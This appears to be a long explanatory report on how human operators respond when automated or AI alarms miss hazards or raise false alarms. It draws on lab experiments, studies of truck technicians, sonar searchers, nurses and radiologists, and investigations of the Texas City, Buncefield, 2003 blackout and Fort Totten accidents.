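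*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) summarises an earlier experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek in which the PPV strongly affected these choices. Only 8% of participants preferred to act on nearly every alert when the PPV was 50%, compared with 90% of participants when it was 90%. At PPVs below 40%, considerably more people ignored nearly all alerts. Real alarms often have a PPV below 30% because the events they are meant to detect are rare.

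People behave differently when they can check an alert. Wiczorek and Meyer cite earlier experiments in which participants with a low-PPV alarm checked most of its alerts against the raw data instead of ignoring them. The cause of a false alarm also affects how people respond. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes air traffic control alarms that persist after the controller has acted, because the automation has not recognised the controller's solution. A controller who understands this can dismiss the alarm without deciding that alerts in general are worthless.

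### An alarm that missed more hazards but led to fewer joint misses

The best evidence that a higher threshold can reduce joint misses comes from Zirk and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. Sixty students calculated and placed orders for chemicals. Every six seconds they also had to decide whether to repair a container of the finished product. The alarm was their only evidence about the container. About 30% of containers were faulty, and every alarm had a d′ of 1.7.

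The students first practised on 100 containers and learned after each one whether they had made a mistake. The researchers then showed them how many of the alarm's diagnoses had been right and wrong. In the main part, the students handled another 100 containers without feedback. One group had an alarm with a single low threshold, another had an alarm with a single high threshold, and two had graded alerts. The counts below are calculated from the published d′, base rate and PPVs.

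| Per 100 containers | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty containers announced | 29 | 22 |
| Faulty containers missed by the alarm | 1 | 8 |
| False alarms | 38 | 10 |
| PPV | 43% | 69% |

The alarm with the higher threshold missed more faulty containers itself, but it led to significantly fewer joint misses than any of the other alarms. All the students who used it made the same number of errors, apparently because they followed it exactly. Their joint misses were therefore only the eight or so that the alarm itself made.

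Most students with the lower threshold acted on only some of the alerts. The alarm itself missed only about one faulty container, so students who acted on more than about three-quarters of the true alerts would have had fewer than eight joint misses, but on average they did not manage this. Performance on the ordering task was about the same with all four alarms.

The scoring explains much of the apparent advantage of miss-prone alarms. Students lost two points for every wrong decision about a container, whether they overlooked a faulty one or repaired a good one. The low-threshold alarm had a PPV of 43%, so a repair after one of its alerts was more likely to be wrong than right. A student who obeyed all of its alerts would have made about 39 errors, while one who ignored them all would have made 30. With the higher threshold, obeying every alert would have led to only 18 errors. The students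 who ignored many alerts from the low-threshold alarm may have been responding sensibly to the scoring, rather than losing trust because of repeated false alarms.

If a missed container had cost more than four times as much as an unnecessary repair, the lower threshold would have been the better choice for students who obeyed every alert. In a plant, a miss may cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as an unnecessary repair. Operators who know this have a much stronger reason to act on doubtful alerts than these students had.

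The high base rate matters even more. Because 30% of containers had faults, a moderate increase in the threshold was enough to raise the PPV to a level at which people would obey the alarm. In the 10,000-hour example, hazards occur in only one hour in a thousand, so reaching a PPV of 69% would require a threshold so high that the alarm caught only about 6% of hazards. Even if operators obeyed every alert, most of the other 94% might still cause accidents.

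Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers would build miss-prone alarms, because others could hold them responsible for events the alarms missed. They see more scope for such alarms in medicine, where a patient's condition often worsens gradually and a higher threshold delays the alert instead of preventing it. The same could be true for a bearing that takes weeks to fail, but not for a pipe that bursts suddenly.

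### How people judge misses they can see

The experiments on operators measure how errors change behaviour, whereas Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked people to judge the errors. In three experiments, each with 33 laypeople, participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Each image appeared beside a copy in which red highlights marked the people a simulated AI had detected. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100.

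In the experiment that compared the two errors, participants rated sequences without errors at 95 on average, sequences with a false alarm at 79 and sequences with a miss at 65. Danger made a much larger difference. The average rating for a miss was 38 when the missed person was on the tracks close to the train, and 80 when the person was off the tracks and far from the train. Müller had told participants that the AI could not assess danger and that its only task was to detect people.

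Some of the overall difference between misses and false alarms came from where they occurred. Many of the missed people were on the tracks, but almost none of the falsely highlighted objects were. When Müller compared only errors beside the tracks, participants rated misses lower than false alarms when the errors were close to the train, but not when they were farther away. Participants seem to have treated a miss as worse mainly when it could lead to a collision.

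This is a sensible way to judge the harm from one error, but it can distort an assessment of the AI. A detector that misses one person on the tracks may be no worse at recognising people than one that misses someone on a distant platform. An inspector assessing the detector should therefore record its hit rate separately from the danger of each miss. Müller expects that AI and railway experts might give very different ratings from these laypeople.

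Unlike operators, participants could also see every person the AI had missed. An operator who never learns of a miss can't judge it harshly or change how much they rely on the absence of an alert. So people may agree that a miss is worse than a false alarm and still change their behaviour more in response to false alarms.

### What the answer depends on

Whether missed targets are worse than false alarms depends first on what each error costs. At the earlier costs of $10 million per accident and $500 per check, the setting that catches 95% of hazards saves about $15 million in accidents compared with the setting that catches 80%. Checking its 1,500 extra false alarms costs about $750,000. The 95% setting is clearly better if operators check every alert and each check reveals any hazard. It loses its advantage if operators check fewer than about 85% of its alerts but would check every alert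 from the 80% setting.

Whether they would keep checking depends partly on the base rate. With the more sensitive setting, only one alert in 200 is true, a PPV of 0.5%. The lowest PPV in these experiments was 18%, for the mildest warning in one of the graded alarms tested by Zirk and colleagues, and ten of the 14 students who received that warning ignored it nearly every time. The students were playing for points and couldn't check, so plant operators may well respond more often, but no experiment described here shows that they would reach 85%.

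Access to the raw data helps with both errors. Operators can check a doubtful alert instead of ignoring it, and they may catch a hazard that the alarm missed. Without such access, operators almost always miss the hazards that the alarm misses, and when the PPV is low, they must choose between many unnecessary shutdowns and the risk of ignoring a real hazard.

Workload limits how many alarms operators can check. For one compressor, the more sensitive setting gives 1.6 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and an operator could easily check them all. For a hundred similar machines, it gives 160, or one every three minutes, compared with one every 12 minutes at the less sensitive setting. Operators who can keep up with the slower rate but not the faster one may have fewer accidents with the less sensitive setting, even though it misses more hazards.

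## Do professionals working with current AI catch its misses?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, and researchers had programmed the alarms' errors. Trained people working with machine-learned systems might do better because they know the raw data well, or worse because they seldom see a good system fail. The evidence is limited. Most studies count misses together with other errors, and none of those below tested working plant operators with an AI that had missed a hazard. The closest evidence comes from truck maintenance and medicine, where trained people catch some of what the AI misses, but a wrong prediction can make them perform much worse than they would alone.

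### A chemical plant with AI guidance

In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were staff who knew the process. One group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures, a second had alarms sorted by priority, a third had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus AI guidance. The AI detected a fault early, then displayed the fault's likely consequences and the steps for recovery.

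In the two easier scenarios, the pressure in a methanol tank fell after a controller or the main nitrogen supply failed. Participants with AI guidance reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster than those who had only the sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, a temperature controller failed, alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating. Participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms in that scenario, which was the only significant difference. The share of participants who failed to control the plant did not differ significantly between these two groups in any scenario.

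Sorting the alarms by priority was associated with fewer failures in the hardest scenario (p = 0.034). But the comparison involved about 30 statistical tests, so chance could easily produce one such result.

The published design includes no condition in which the AI missed a fault, so the experiment measures only the benefit of guidance that works. The group without AI guidance can't show what happens when guidance fails, because its members never had the chance to depend on the AI. Someone who has come to expect early guidance might wait for it and lose time that a person without it would have used.

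*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants in the same simulator did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some stopped using the AI when its advice seemed to conflict with those procedures. After only an hour of training, the participants probably depended on the AI too little for a miss to do much harm.

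Some participants, however, turned to the AI only when they had too little time to follow the full procedure. If it had missed the fault, they would have had no time left to diagnose it themselves.

### Truck technicians and the breakdowns nobody predicted

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied professionals using a machine-learned tool at work. Several hundred technicians maintained a large fleet of heavy trucks, each typically responsible for 30 to 60 of them. In March 2020 the company bought a tool that gives an alert when a truck's engine is likely to break down. The study covers about 700 trucks and compares about six months before the purchase with 20 months that began a year after it.

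The tool used only sensor readings and fault codes that the technicians could already see, but a typical truck produced about 100,000 readings and 136 fault codes a month, far more than anyone could follow.

A high-severity alert preceded only 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of the weeks in which a truck did not break down. Some of the other breakdowns may have followed a medium-severity alert, which was a less accurate predictor. The 21.4% probably understates the hit rate, because a repair after an alert may prevent the breakdown that would have counted as a hit. Technicians repaired the truck in 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alert. If every repair prevented a breakdown and technicians chose which trucks to repair regardless of their true risk, the hit rate would be about 28%, and high-severity alerts would still miss more than two breakdowns in three.

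The technicians did not assume that a truck without an alert was healthy. They made an unscheduled engine repair in about 10.5% of truck-weeks. High-severity alerts appeared in fewer than 3% of truck-weeks, so technicians must have made about nine in ten of these repairs without one. They had good reason to, because breakdowns occurred in about 1.5% of truck-weeks and, by Bayes' rule, the absence of a high-severity alert lowered that risk only to about 1.2%.

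Even so, Harris and Yellen conclude that the tool was most valuable when it gave no alert. They used the technicians' repair decisions to infer how risky the technicians thought each truck was, with and without the tool. They then simulated 500,000 truck-years under each set of beliefs, with the same cost per repair. With the tool, yearly repair costs fell by about $300 per truck and breakdown costs rose by about $60. Technicians without the tool sometimes greatly overestimated a truck's risk and made an expensive repair it didn't need, which technicians with the tool hardly ever did.

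Harris and Yellen assume that a breakdown costs $5,000. An extra $60 per truck each year therefore equals the cost of one more breakdown for every 83 trucks, or about eight a year in a fleet of 700. That increases breakdowns by less than 2%, and the saving on repairs easily covers the cost. If technicians made the same decisions, the extra breakdowns would outweigh the saving once each cost more than about $25,000, so a plant where a missed fault could cost millions could not accept them.

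These savings depend on the model. A direct comparison of the two periods found no significant change in how often trucks were repaired or broke down, and the pandemic had changed repair costs in between. Harris and Yellen also suggest, but did not test, that technicians may feel less need for caution with the tool because the lack of an alert gives them "cover" if the truck breaks down. If so, a technician might skip a check because they feel protected from blame rather than because they trust the AI, and better information about the AI's error rate would not change that.

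Maintenance records of this kind also cannot show what share of the tool's misses the technicians caught. When a technician repairs a truck that had no alert, nobody learns whether it would have broken down, so a successful catch looks the same in the records as an unnecessary repair. Someone would have to examine the replaced parts to tell them apart.

### Trained searchers with imperfect cues

Sonar search allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can put known targets into the images. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 military personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor. The participants searched long sonar scans in four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours. In three sessions, a simulated cueing system circled possible targets.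 It performed like systems in service, so it missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The researchers withheld its error rates for security reasons.

When the participants were rested, they found 79.4% of the main targets with the cues and 78.7% without them, so the cues neither helped nor did measurable harm. Smith and colleagues do not report separate results for the targets that the system missed.

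Their other figures allow a rough estimate. Rested participants rejected about 22% of the correct cues, and each rejection counted as a miss, so they found at most about 78% of the cued targets. To reach 79.4% overall, they must have found at least 79% of the uncued targets, about the same share as they found with no cueing system.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each scan contained only five main targets and few of them can have lacked a cue. The calculation also does not work for the later sessions, in which tired participants rejected fewer correct cues. Overall detection stayed at about 78% to 80% in those sessions, but participants' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

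These personnel searched the whole scan regardless of what the system did, because finding objects was their job. A miss is more likely to cause harm when an alarm lets the operator turn to other work.

### Nurses given a wrong prediction

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested an AI that predicts medical emergencies. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. The patients came from past intensive-care cases, so the researchers knew which had become emergencies.

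Participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every case. In some cases they also saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on relevant data, or both. A miss in this experiment was a low estimate for a patient who was about to need urgent care.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without help. A loss of 100% therefore means that the AI shifted their concern by as much as the normal difference in concern between an emergency and a non-emergency.

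These figures combine predictions that understated the danger with predictions that overstated it. Participants made mistakes in both directions, and some rated emergencies as non-emergencies, but the figures don't show how many emergencies they overlooked. The figures also describe the most misleading predictions rather than a typical error. Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the results apply more to students than to experienced staff.

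The result is still worrying for plants, because the participants had the raw data. The AI did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so participants could have corrected those errors. Further analysis indicated that they did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and the researchers do not attribute this to lack of effort. The AI's notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted its prediction.

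However, a low estimate on the screen differs somewhat from a silent alarm, because the AI showed its prediction as a solid red bar that participants had to consider for every patient. Skitka's students did worse when their aid gave wrong instructions than when it failed to announce an event. A plant display that labels a compressor "low risk" may therefore mislead an operator more than one that shows nothing. No experiment described here compares the two displays for the same missed hazard.

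### Radiologists and the cancers that software overlooked

Medicine has the longest record of research on misses, because researchers can assemble images with confirmed diagnoses and compare how people read them with and without software. Much of the early work used computer-aided detection, the type of mammogram software that Alberdi and colleagues studied. *The message matters* summarises several of those experiments, in which people missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly. They missed more cancers than people without software when it failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong area.

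Skitka found the same pattern when an aid failed to announce events to students, which suggests that the effect is not limited to flight simulators. The finding does not establish how large the effect is among radiologists, because laboratory studies of mammogram search often use untrained participants.

Newer deep-learning software misses fewer abnormalities, but those it misses tend to be hard to see. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* tested such software on chest X-rays with 65 abnormalities. The software found 42 of the 45 distinct ones but only 10 of the 20 obscure ones. Without its help, expert doctors found 78% of all the abnormalities and non-experts found 66%.

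The software missed 13 abnormalities, 12 of which were found by at least one doctor. But the published totals imply that 12 doctors read each image. Even if each doctor had only a one-in-five chance of seeing a missed abnormality, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of them would see it. The result therefore doesn't show that a doctor working alone would usually find what the software missed, and a control room rarely has 12 people checking the same trend.

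Hospitals now use AI in routine screening on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which the AI labelled 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these examinations, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for examinations that the AI left unclassified.

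The label may not have caused all of that difference, because the AI would tend to label the easiest images as normal, and radiologists would probably read those faster anyway. Shorter checks also make sense when the AI has already removed most of the suspicious cases, as they did for the compressor operator with a good alarm. But a radiologist who spends 16 seconds on an image is less likely to see a faint cancer that the AI missed.

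The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. The programme's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than that of the control group, which did not use AI. The improvement therefore did not depend on radiologists catching the AI's misses. This is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but it does not show what share of those misses radiologists caught. When few cancers remain among the images labelled normal, radiologists could overlook most of them without much effect on the overall detection rate.

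### Experience and errors of other kinds

Other experiments show how strongly AI advice affects radiologists, but most don't separate misses from other errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

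| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. A wrong category can overstate the danger as well as understate it, so these figures are not miss rates.

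Experience protected readers more in a study of false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each experience level seems to have had only three readers, so individual differences could explain much of this result.

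Skill at rejecting an AI's false alarms may not help experts catch its misses, because a miss, unlike a false alarm, gives them nothing specific to examine. AI Frontiers reports that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, so a plant can't safely assume that its senior operators will catch what the AI misses.

Professionals can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human.

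This result also covers errors in general, not just misses. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but wrongly flagged more healthy women, so many of the corrected opinions were probably false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%).

### Drivers who lost nothing when a warning failed

Misses don't always make people perform worse than they would unaided. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young licensed drivers dashcam clips of one to five seconds, each containing a hazard such as a car pulling out. Drivers had to indicate as fast as possible whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In one part of the experiment, beeps announced 80% of the hazards and the rest came without warning.

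The beeps made drivers faster, especially when the beep came half a second before the hazard, but drivers did not come to depend on them. When there was no beep, drivers responded to hazards about as fast, and located them about as accurately, as they did in another part of the experiment that had no beeps.

A second experiment added false alarms. Another 48 drivers watched clips, only half of which contained a hazard, and the beeps were right either 80% or 50% of the time. Drivers now detected hazards about equally well and equally fast with or without a beep, even when the beeps were right 80% of the time. They seem to have ignored the beeps, so the system's misses could not harm them, but its correct warnings didn't help them either.

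The study tested young drivers with simple warning tones that the researchers had programmed, so it doesn't directly answer the question about professionals and AI. But it does show conditions in which misses are nearly harmless. The drivers only had to look for hazards, hazards were very common, and the drivers learned after every clip whether they had been right. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants likewise caught the automation's failures when monitoring was their only task. Control rooms seldom have any of these conditions.

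### What carries over to a plant

The settings differ in how common hazards are, whether anyone checks when the AI finds nothing, and how people learn of a miss. The compressor figures in the table come from the 10,000-hour example.

| Setting | How common hazards are | Who looks if the AI finds nothing | When people learn of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving clips | 50% to 100% of clips | The driver, every time | Seconds later |
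| Breast screening | Under 1% of examinations | A radiologist, in the programmes described | Often months or years later |
| Truck maintenance | About 1.5% of truck-weeks | A technician, if they choose to | When the truck breaks down |
| Compressor | 0.1% of hours | The operator, if they choose to | Often never |

Breast screening is a better model for a plant than most experiments are, because cancers in screening, like hazards in a plant, are rare. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that less than 1% of screening mammograms have a cancer. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. That many errors could have made the radiologists suspicious, yet most of their answers were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Operators with a much better AI would have less reason for suspicion, so rarer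 errors probably wouldn't make them any more likely to catch a miss.

Radiologists in the screening programmes open every image, whereas a plant operator may not look at all while the alarm is silent. Catch rates from medicine are therefore likely to overestimate how often operators would catch a missed hazard that develops quickly in a plant.

Slow hazards may be easier to catch, because an operator can look at a warming bearing every day for weeks, while a radiologist usually sees an image once. If each daily look had a one-in-five chance of revealing the fault, and the looks were independent, ten looks would reveal it 89% of the time. But the looks may not be independent, because an operator who has decided that a slightly warm bearing is normal will probably decide the same the next day.

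The medical studies described here don't show how people respond to a miss while the danger is growing and other alarms are sounding. A radiologist can study an image for another minute without the patient getting worse, but a reactor keeps heating while the operator thinks. In the formaldehyde plant study, some participants turned to the AI when time was short.

The difference in feedback comes partly from how the two industries keep and use records. When a woman develops cancer between screenings, researchers can re-examine her earlier images. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts* cites reviews that found signs of an abnormality on the earlier images in 16% to 27% of such cases. Plants could do a similar review after a failure. Amazu and colleagues note that plants already store records of how operators respond to alarms but rarely analyse them.

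Researchers could also test working plant operators directly, by giving them an AI that performs well for long enough to earn their trust and then misses one fault. A second group would face the same fault without ever having had the AI. Each operator should face only one miss, because a second would no longer be a surprise. If unaided operators caught 70% of such faults and operators with the AI caught 40%, about 42 people in each group, slightly fewer in total than ran the formaldehyde plant, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

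## What has happened when a plant or network gave no warning?

The evidence on trained people so far comes from simulators, stored images and maintenance records. Accident investigations add cases in which working operators faced a growing hazard without the warning they expected. The four accidents below show how people act when an alarm doesn't sound, but they can't show how often AI misses hazards, because the systems were all conventional automation, such as level gauges, alarm limits and the circuits that detect trains. In all four, a sensor or monitor had failed, which is only one of the three ways an AI alarm can miss a hazard.

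### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot distillation tower. The startup procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom. The official investigation, the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes how the tower filled almost to the top without anyone noticing. (The CSB is the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.)

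The tower had two high-level alarms. One used the same level transmitter as the control-room display, and the other had its own switch. During the night, operators filled the tower past the levels that should have triggered both. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on all morning. It meant little to the operators, who routinely overfilled the tower at startup because the level usually dropped later and too little liquid could damage equipment downstream. The second alarm never sounded because worn and misaligned parts had jammed its mechanism, and nobody noticed that it hadn't gone off.

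The day operator resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. and closed the outlet valve because he believed he had been told not to send the product to storage. The transmitter measured the level only in the bottom nine feet of the tower and was calibrated incorrectly for the hot liquid, so its reading fell while the tower filled.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
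| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the reading looked normal to him, and he took the silence of the second alarm as confirmation. But the alarm's limit was 78% of the transmitter's range and the display had read 97% when he started, so the alarm should already have been on. He had no way of knowing this, because the limit did not appear in the procedure, the control data or the training materials.

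Other evidence was available but hard to use. Liquid was entering the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day. A faulty reading showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, when hardly any was. Even with that error, comparing the two flows would have shown about 2,000 barrels accumulating over three hours, while the displayed level fell. But the flows appeared on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. The tower's sight glass, for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years.

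At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose sharply. The crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier startups, and opened a valve to relieve the pressure. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe and forced open the relief valves. The liquid ran into a drum and shot out of its open stack. The high-level alarm on that drum had a damaged float and registered only as the vapour exploded, at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near trailers beside the unit, and injured 180.

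The CSB does not put the main blame on the operator. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was also running two other units. Supervisors had known before the startup that the transmitter needed repair, but postponed the work for lack of time. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop, also for lack of time. The supervisor then certified on a signed form that the tests were complete.

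### Buncefield: a gauge that stopped moving

Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot near London. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators of major accident hazards, traces the overflow to two separate faults. At 3:05 a.m., while petrol was flowing in from a pipeline, the tank's gauge stuck. Its three high-level alarms all depended on the gauge's reading, so none could sound.

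An independent switch should then have closed the valves and sounded its own alarm. The switch had a test lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The company that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, the lever could drop and disable the switch.

Control-room staff at Buncefield "worked to alarms": they let a tank fill and acted when an alarm sounded. This is reliance in Meyer's sense, and the layout of the control room encouraged it. Supervisors had one screen for all the tanks and could fully view only one tank at a time. That night, this tank's window was at or near the back of a stack of several others.

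Anyone who had brought the window forward twice, an hour apart, would have seen the same level both times. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour. That rate would have added about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, between the gauge sticking and the overflow at 5:37 a.m. But a steady level could also have been normal, because a tank could fill from a pipeline while it supplied lorries at the loading bays. Staff at another site controlled this pipeline, and the supervisors at Buncefield had no independent way to see whether it was running or how fast. Investigators also found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

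Lorry drivers and passers-by eventually warned the staff after seeing a white cloud spreading from the tank. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m., which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

### The 2003 blackout: alarm software that had stalled

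On 14 August 2003, a software failure left FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, without alarms. The company relied on a program that raised an alarm whenever a line or another piece of equipment changed to a problem state. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the program stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14 and had no function to report its own failure.

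At 14:32 the neighbouring company, AEP, called about a high-voltage line that had just disconnected and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant to FirstEnergy's system. Between 15:05 and 15:41 FirstEnergy lost three of its largest lines, each after touching an overgrown tree. Every loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbours, grid coordinators and a nuclear plant also called, and the operators were surprised to hear of problems their own system had not shown.

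Although the alarms had failed, the control system generally went on collecting correct measurements. To find the trouble, the operators would have had to search through a large number of displays by hand, and they saw no reason to. The failure of two servers made such a search even harder from 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on the paper charts drew flat lines. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed the charts.

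The company's computer staff knew that something was wrong, because the servers had automatically paged them. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed that they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not tell the control room about the failure or ask whether the alarms were working again. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid one. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American body for grid reliability, puts the delay before operators suspected the fault at more than 90 minutes. By then the operators considered the grid too fragile to risk a full restart of the control system. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00 and affected about 50 million people.

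Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to reduce the load on the other lines after the first one failed, though the alarms would not have kept the trees off the lines.

### Fort Totten: a train the system could not detect

On the Washington metro, the rails carry an electrical signal in each section of track. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, which tells the control system that the section is occupied. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports that on 22 June 2009, faulty electronics near Fort Totten station produced a stray signal that resembled the real one, so a section with a train in it appeared empty. The system had missed almost every train in that section for five days.

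That afternoon, train 214 was following another train closely and had slowed down. When it entered the faulty section, the system no longer detected it. The system sends speed commands only to trains it detects, and a train without a command stops as a precaution, so train 214 stopped inside the section. Its driver saw a speed limit of zero, assumed the train in front was too close, and waited.

According to a later NTSB letter, the system should have kept the next train, number 112, at a safe distance from train 214. It did so at first, and train 112 stopped. The driver told the passengers that there was a train ahead. Then the system stopped detecting train 214, and at 4:57:20 p.m. train 112 received a command to travel at 55 miles per hour. Train 112 was under automatic control and started to accelerate. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train. The driver pressed the emergency brake,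 but the trains collided about 48 seconds after the command. The driver and eight other people aboard train 112 died.

The driver had no evidence to check until she could see the other train. From experience, she would have expected the speed command to return as soon as the line ahead was clear. The NTSB cites the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues to explain why someone in her position would trust a system that had always worked. She died in the collision, so the investigators had to infer what she was thinking.

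Controllers at the metro's headquarters had a display of the whole line, but it used data from the same track sections. The software raised about 8,000 alarms a week, or one every 75 seconds, about sections that wrongly appeared occupied or empty. Because there were so many, the metro classed them as minor, and the computer deleted any that a controller had not acknowledged within a minute. The display also created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. To get rid of them, the software removed any train that had vanished from the track data for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. This fix meant that it would also remove a real train if the sensors lost it for that long.

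### What the operators could have checked

| Accident | Other evidence available | Who knew about the fault | Did one fault disable both warning and display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Flows on separate screens, rising pressure | Supervisors knew about the transmitter, but nobody had noticed the dead alarm | No, the display and the second alarm failed separately |
| Buncefield | A level that did not change | Staff knew that the gauge tended to stick, but not that the switch was disabled | Yes for the gauge and its three alarms; the switch had its own fault |
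| Blackout | Live grid data, phone calls | Computer staff knew about the servers, but not about the alarms | No, most of the data stayed available |
| Fort Totten | None for the driver until too late | Nobody at the controls, though stored data showed the fault | Yes, the track section supplied both |

The FirstEnergy operators were slow to recognise the problem even though they had independent evidence of it, both in correct data and in phone calls telling them what was happening. They gave more weight to the silence of their own alarms than to the calls. That silence should not have affected their opinion, because a dead alarm has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, and by the earlier formula its silence leaves the odds of a hazard unchanged. If the alarms had been working, their silence would have been some reason to doubt the calls.

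An operator usually can't be sure whether a silent alarm is working or has failed. Suppose an alarm has a false-alarm rate of 5% and, when it works, catches 99.9% of hazards. If it is certainly working, silence divides the odds of a hazard by 950. If there is a 1% chance that it has failed, silence divides them by only about 86. For the compressor alarm that catches 80% of hazards, the same 1% chance lowers the figure only from 4.75 to about 4.6. With a very good alarm, most of the risk in a silent hour comes from the possibility that the alarm has failed.

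The displays made the problem harder to suspect. The Texas City transmitter showed a believable level that was slowly falling, and the Buncefield gauge showed the last level it had measured. If the screens had gone blank, someone would probably have checked. An AI alarm using data from the Texas City transmitter would have received the same believable numbers. It might have detected the contradiction if it had also compared the flows into and out of the tower, but that comparison is a simple subtraction and doesn't require AI.

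Texas City also differs from the laboratory studies because its operator had a false reading as well as a silent alarm, and investigators can't separate their effects. He might have ignored the alarm's silence if the display had shown the true level.

### How long a dead alarm can go unnoticed

In a control room with frequent alarms, a long silence is a sign that the alarm has failed. The compressor operator lacks this clue. If a grid's alarms normally arrived at random, once every ten minutes on average (an illustrative figure), the chance of 88 minutes without any would be about 1 in 6,600.

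An hour without an alert is normal for the compressor. The next table shows, for each of the four settings in the 10,000-hour example, how long the silence must last before a working alarm would have less than a 5% chance of staying silent that long.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Silence becomes suspicious after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 13 hours |
| 80% | 5% | 58 hours |
| 56% | 1% | 12 days |
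| 27% | 0.1% | 98 days |

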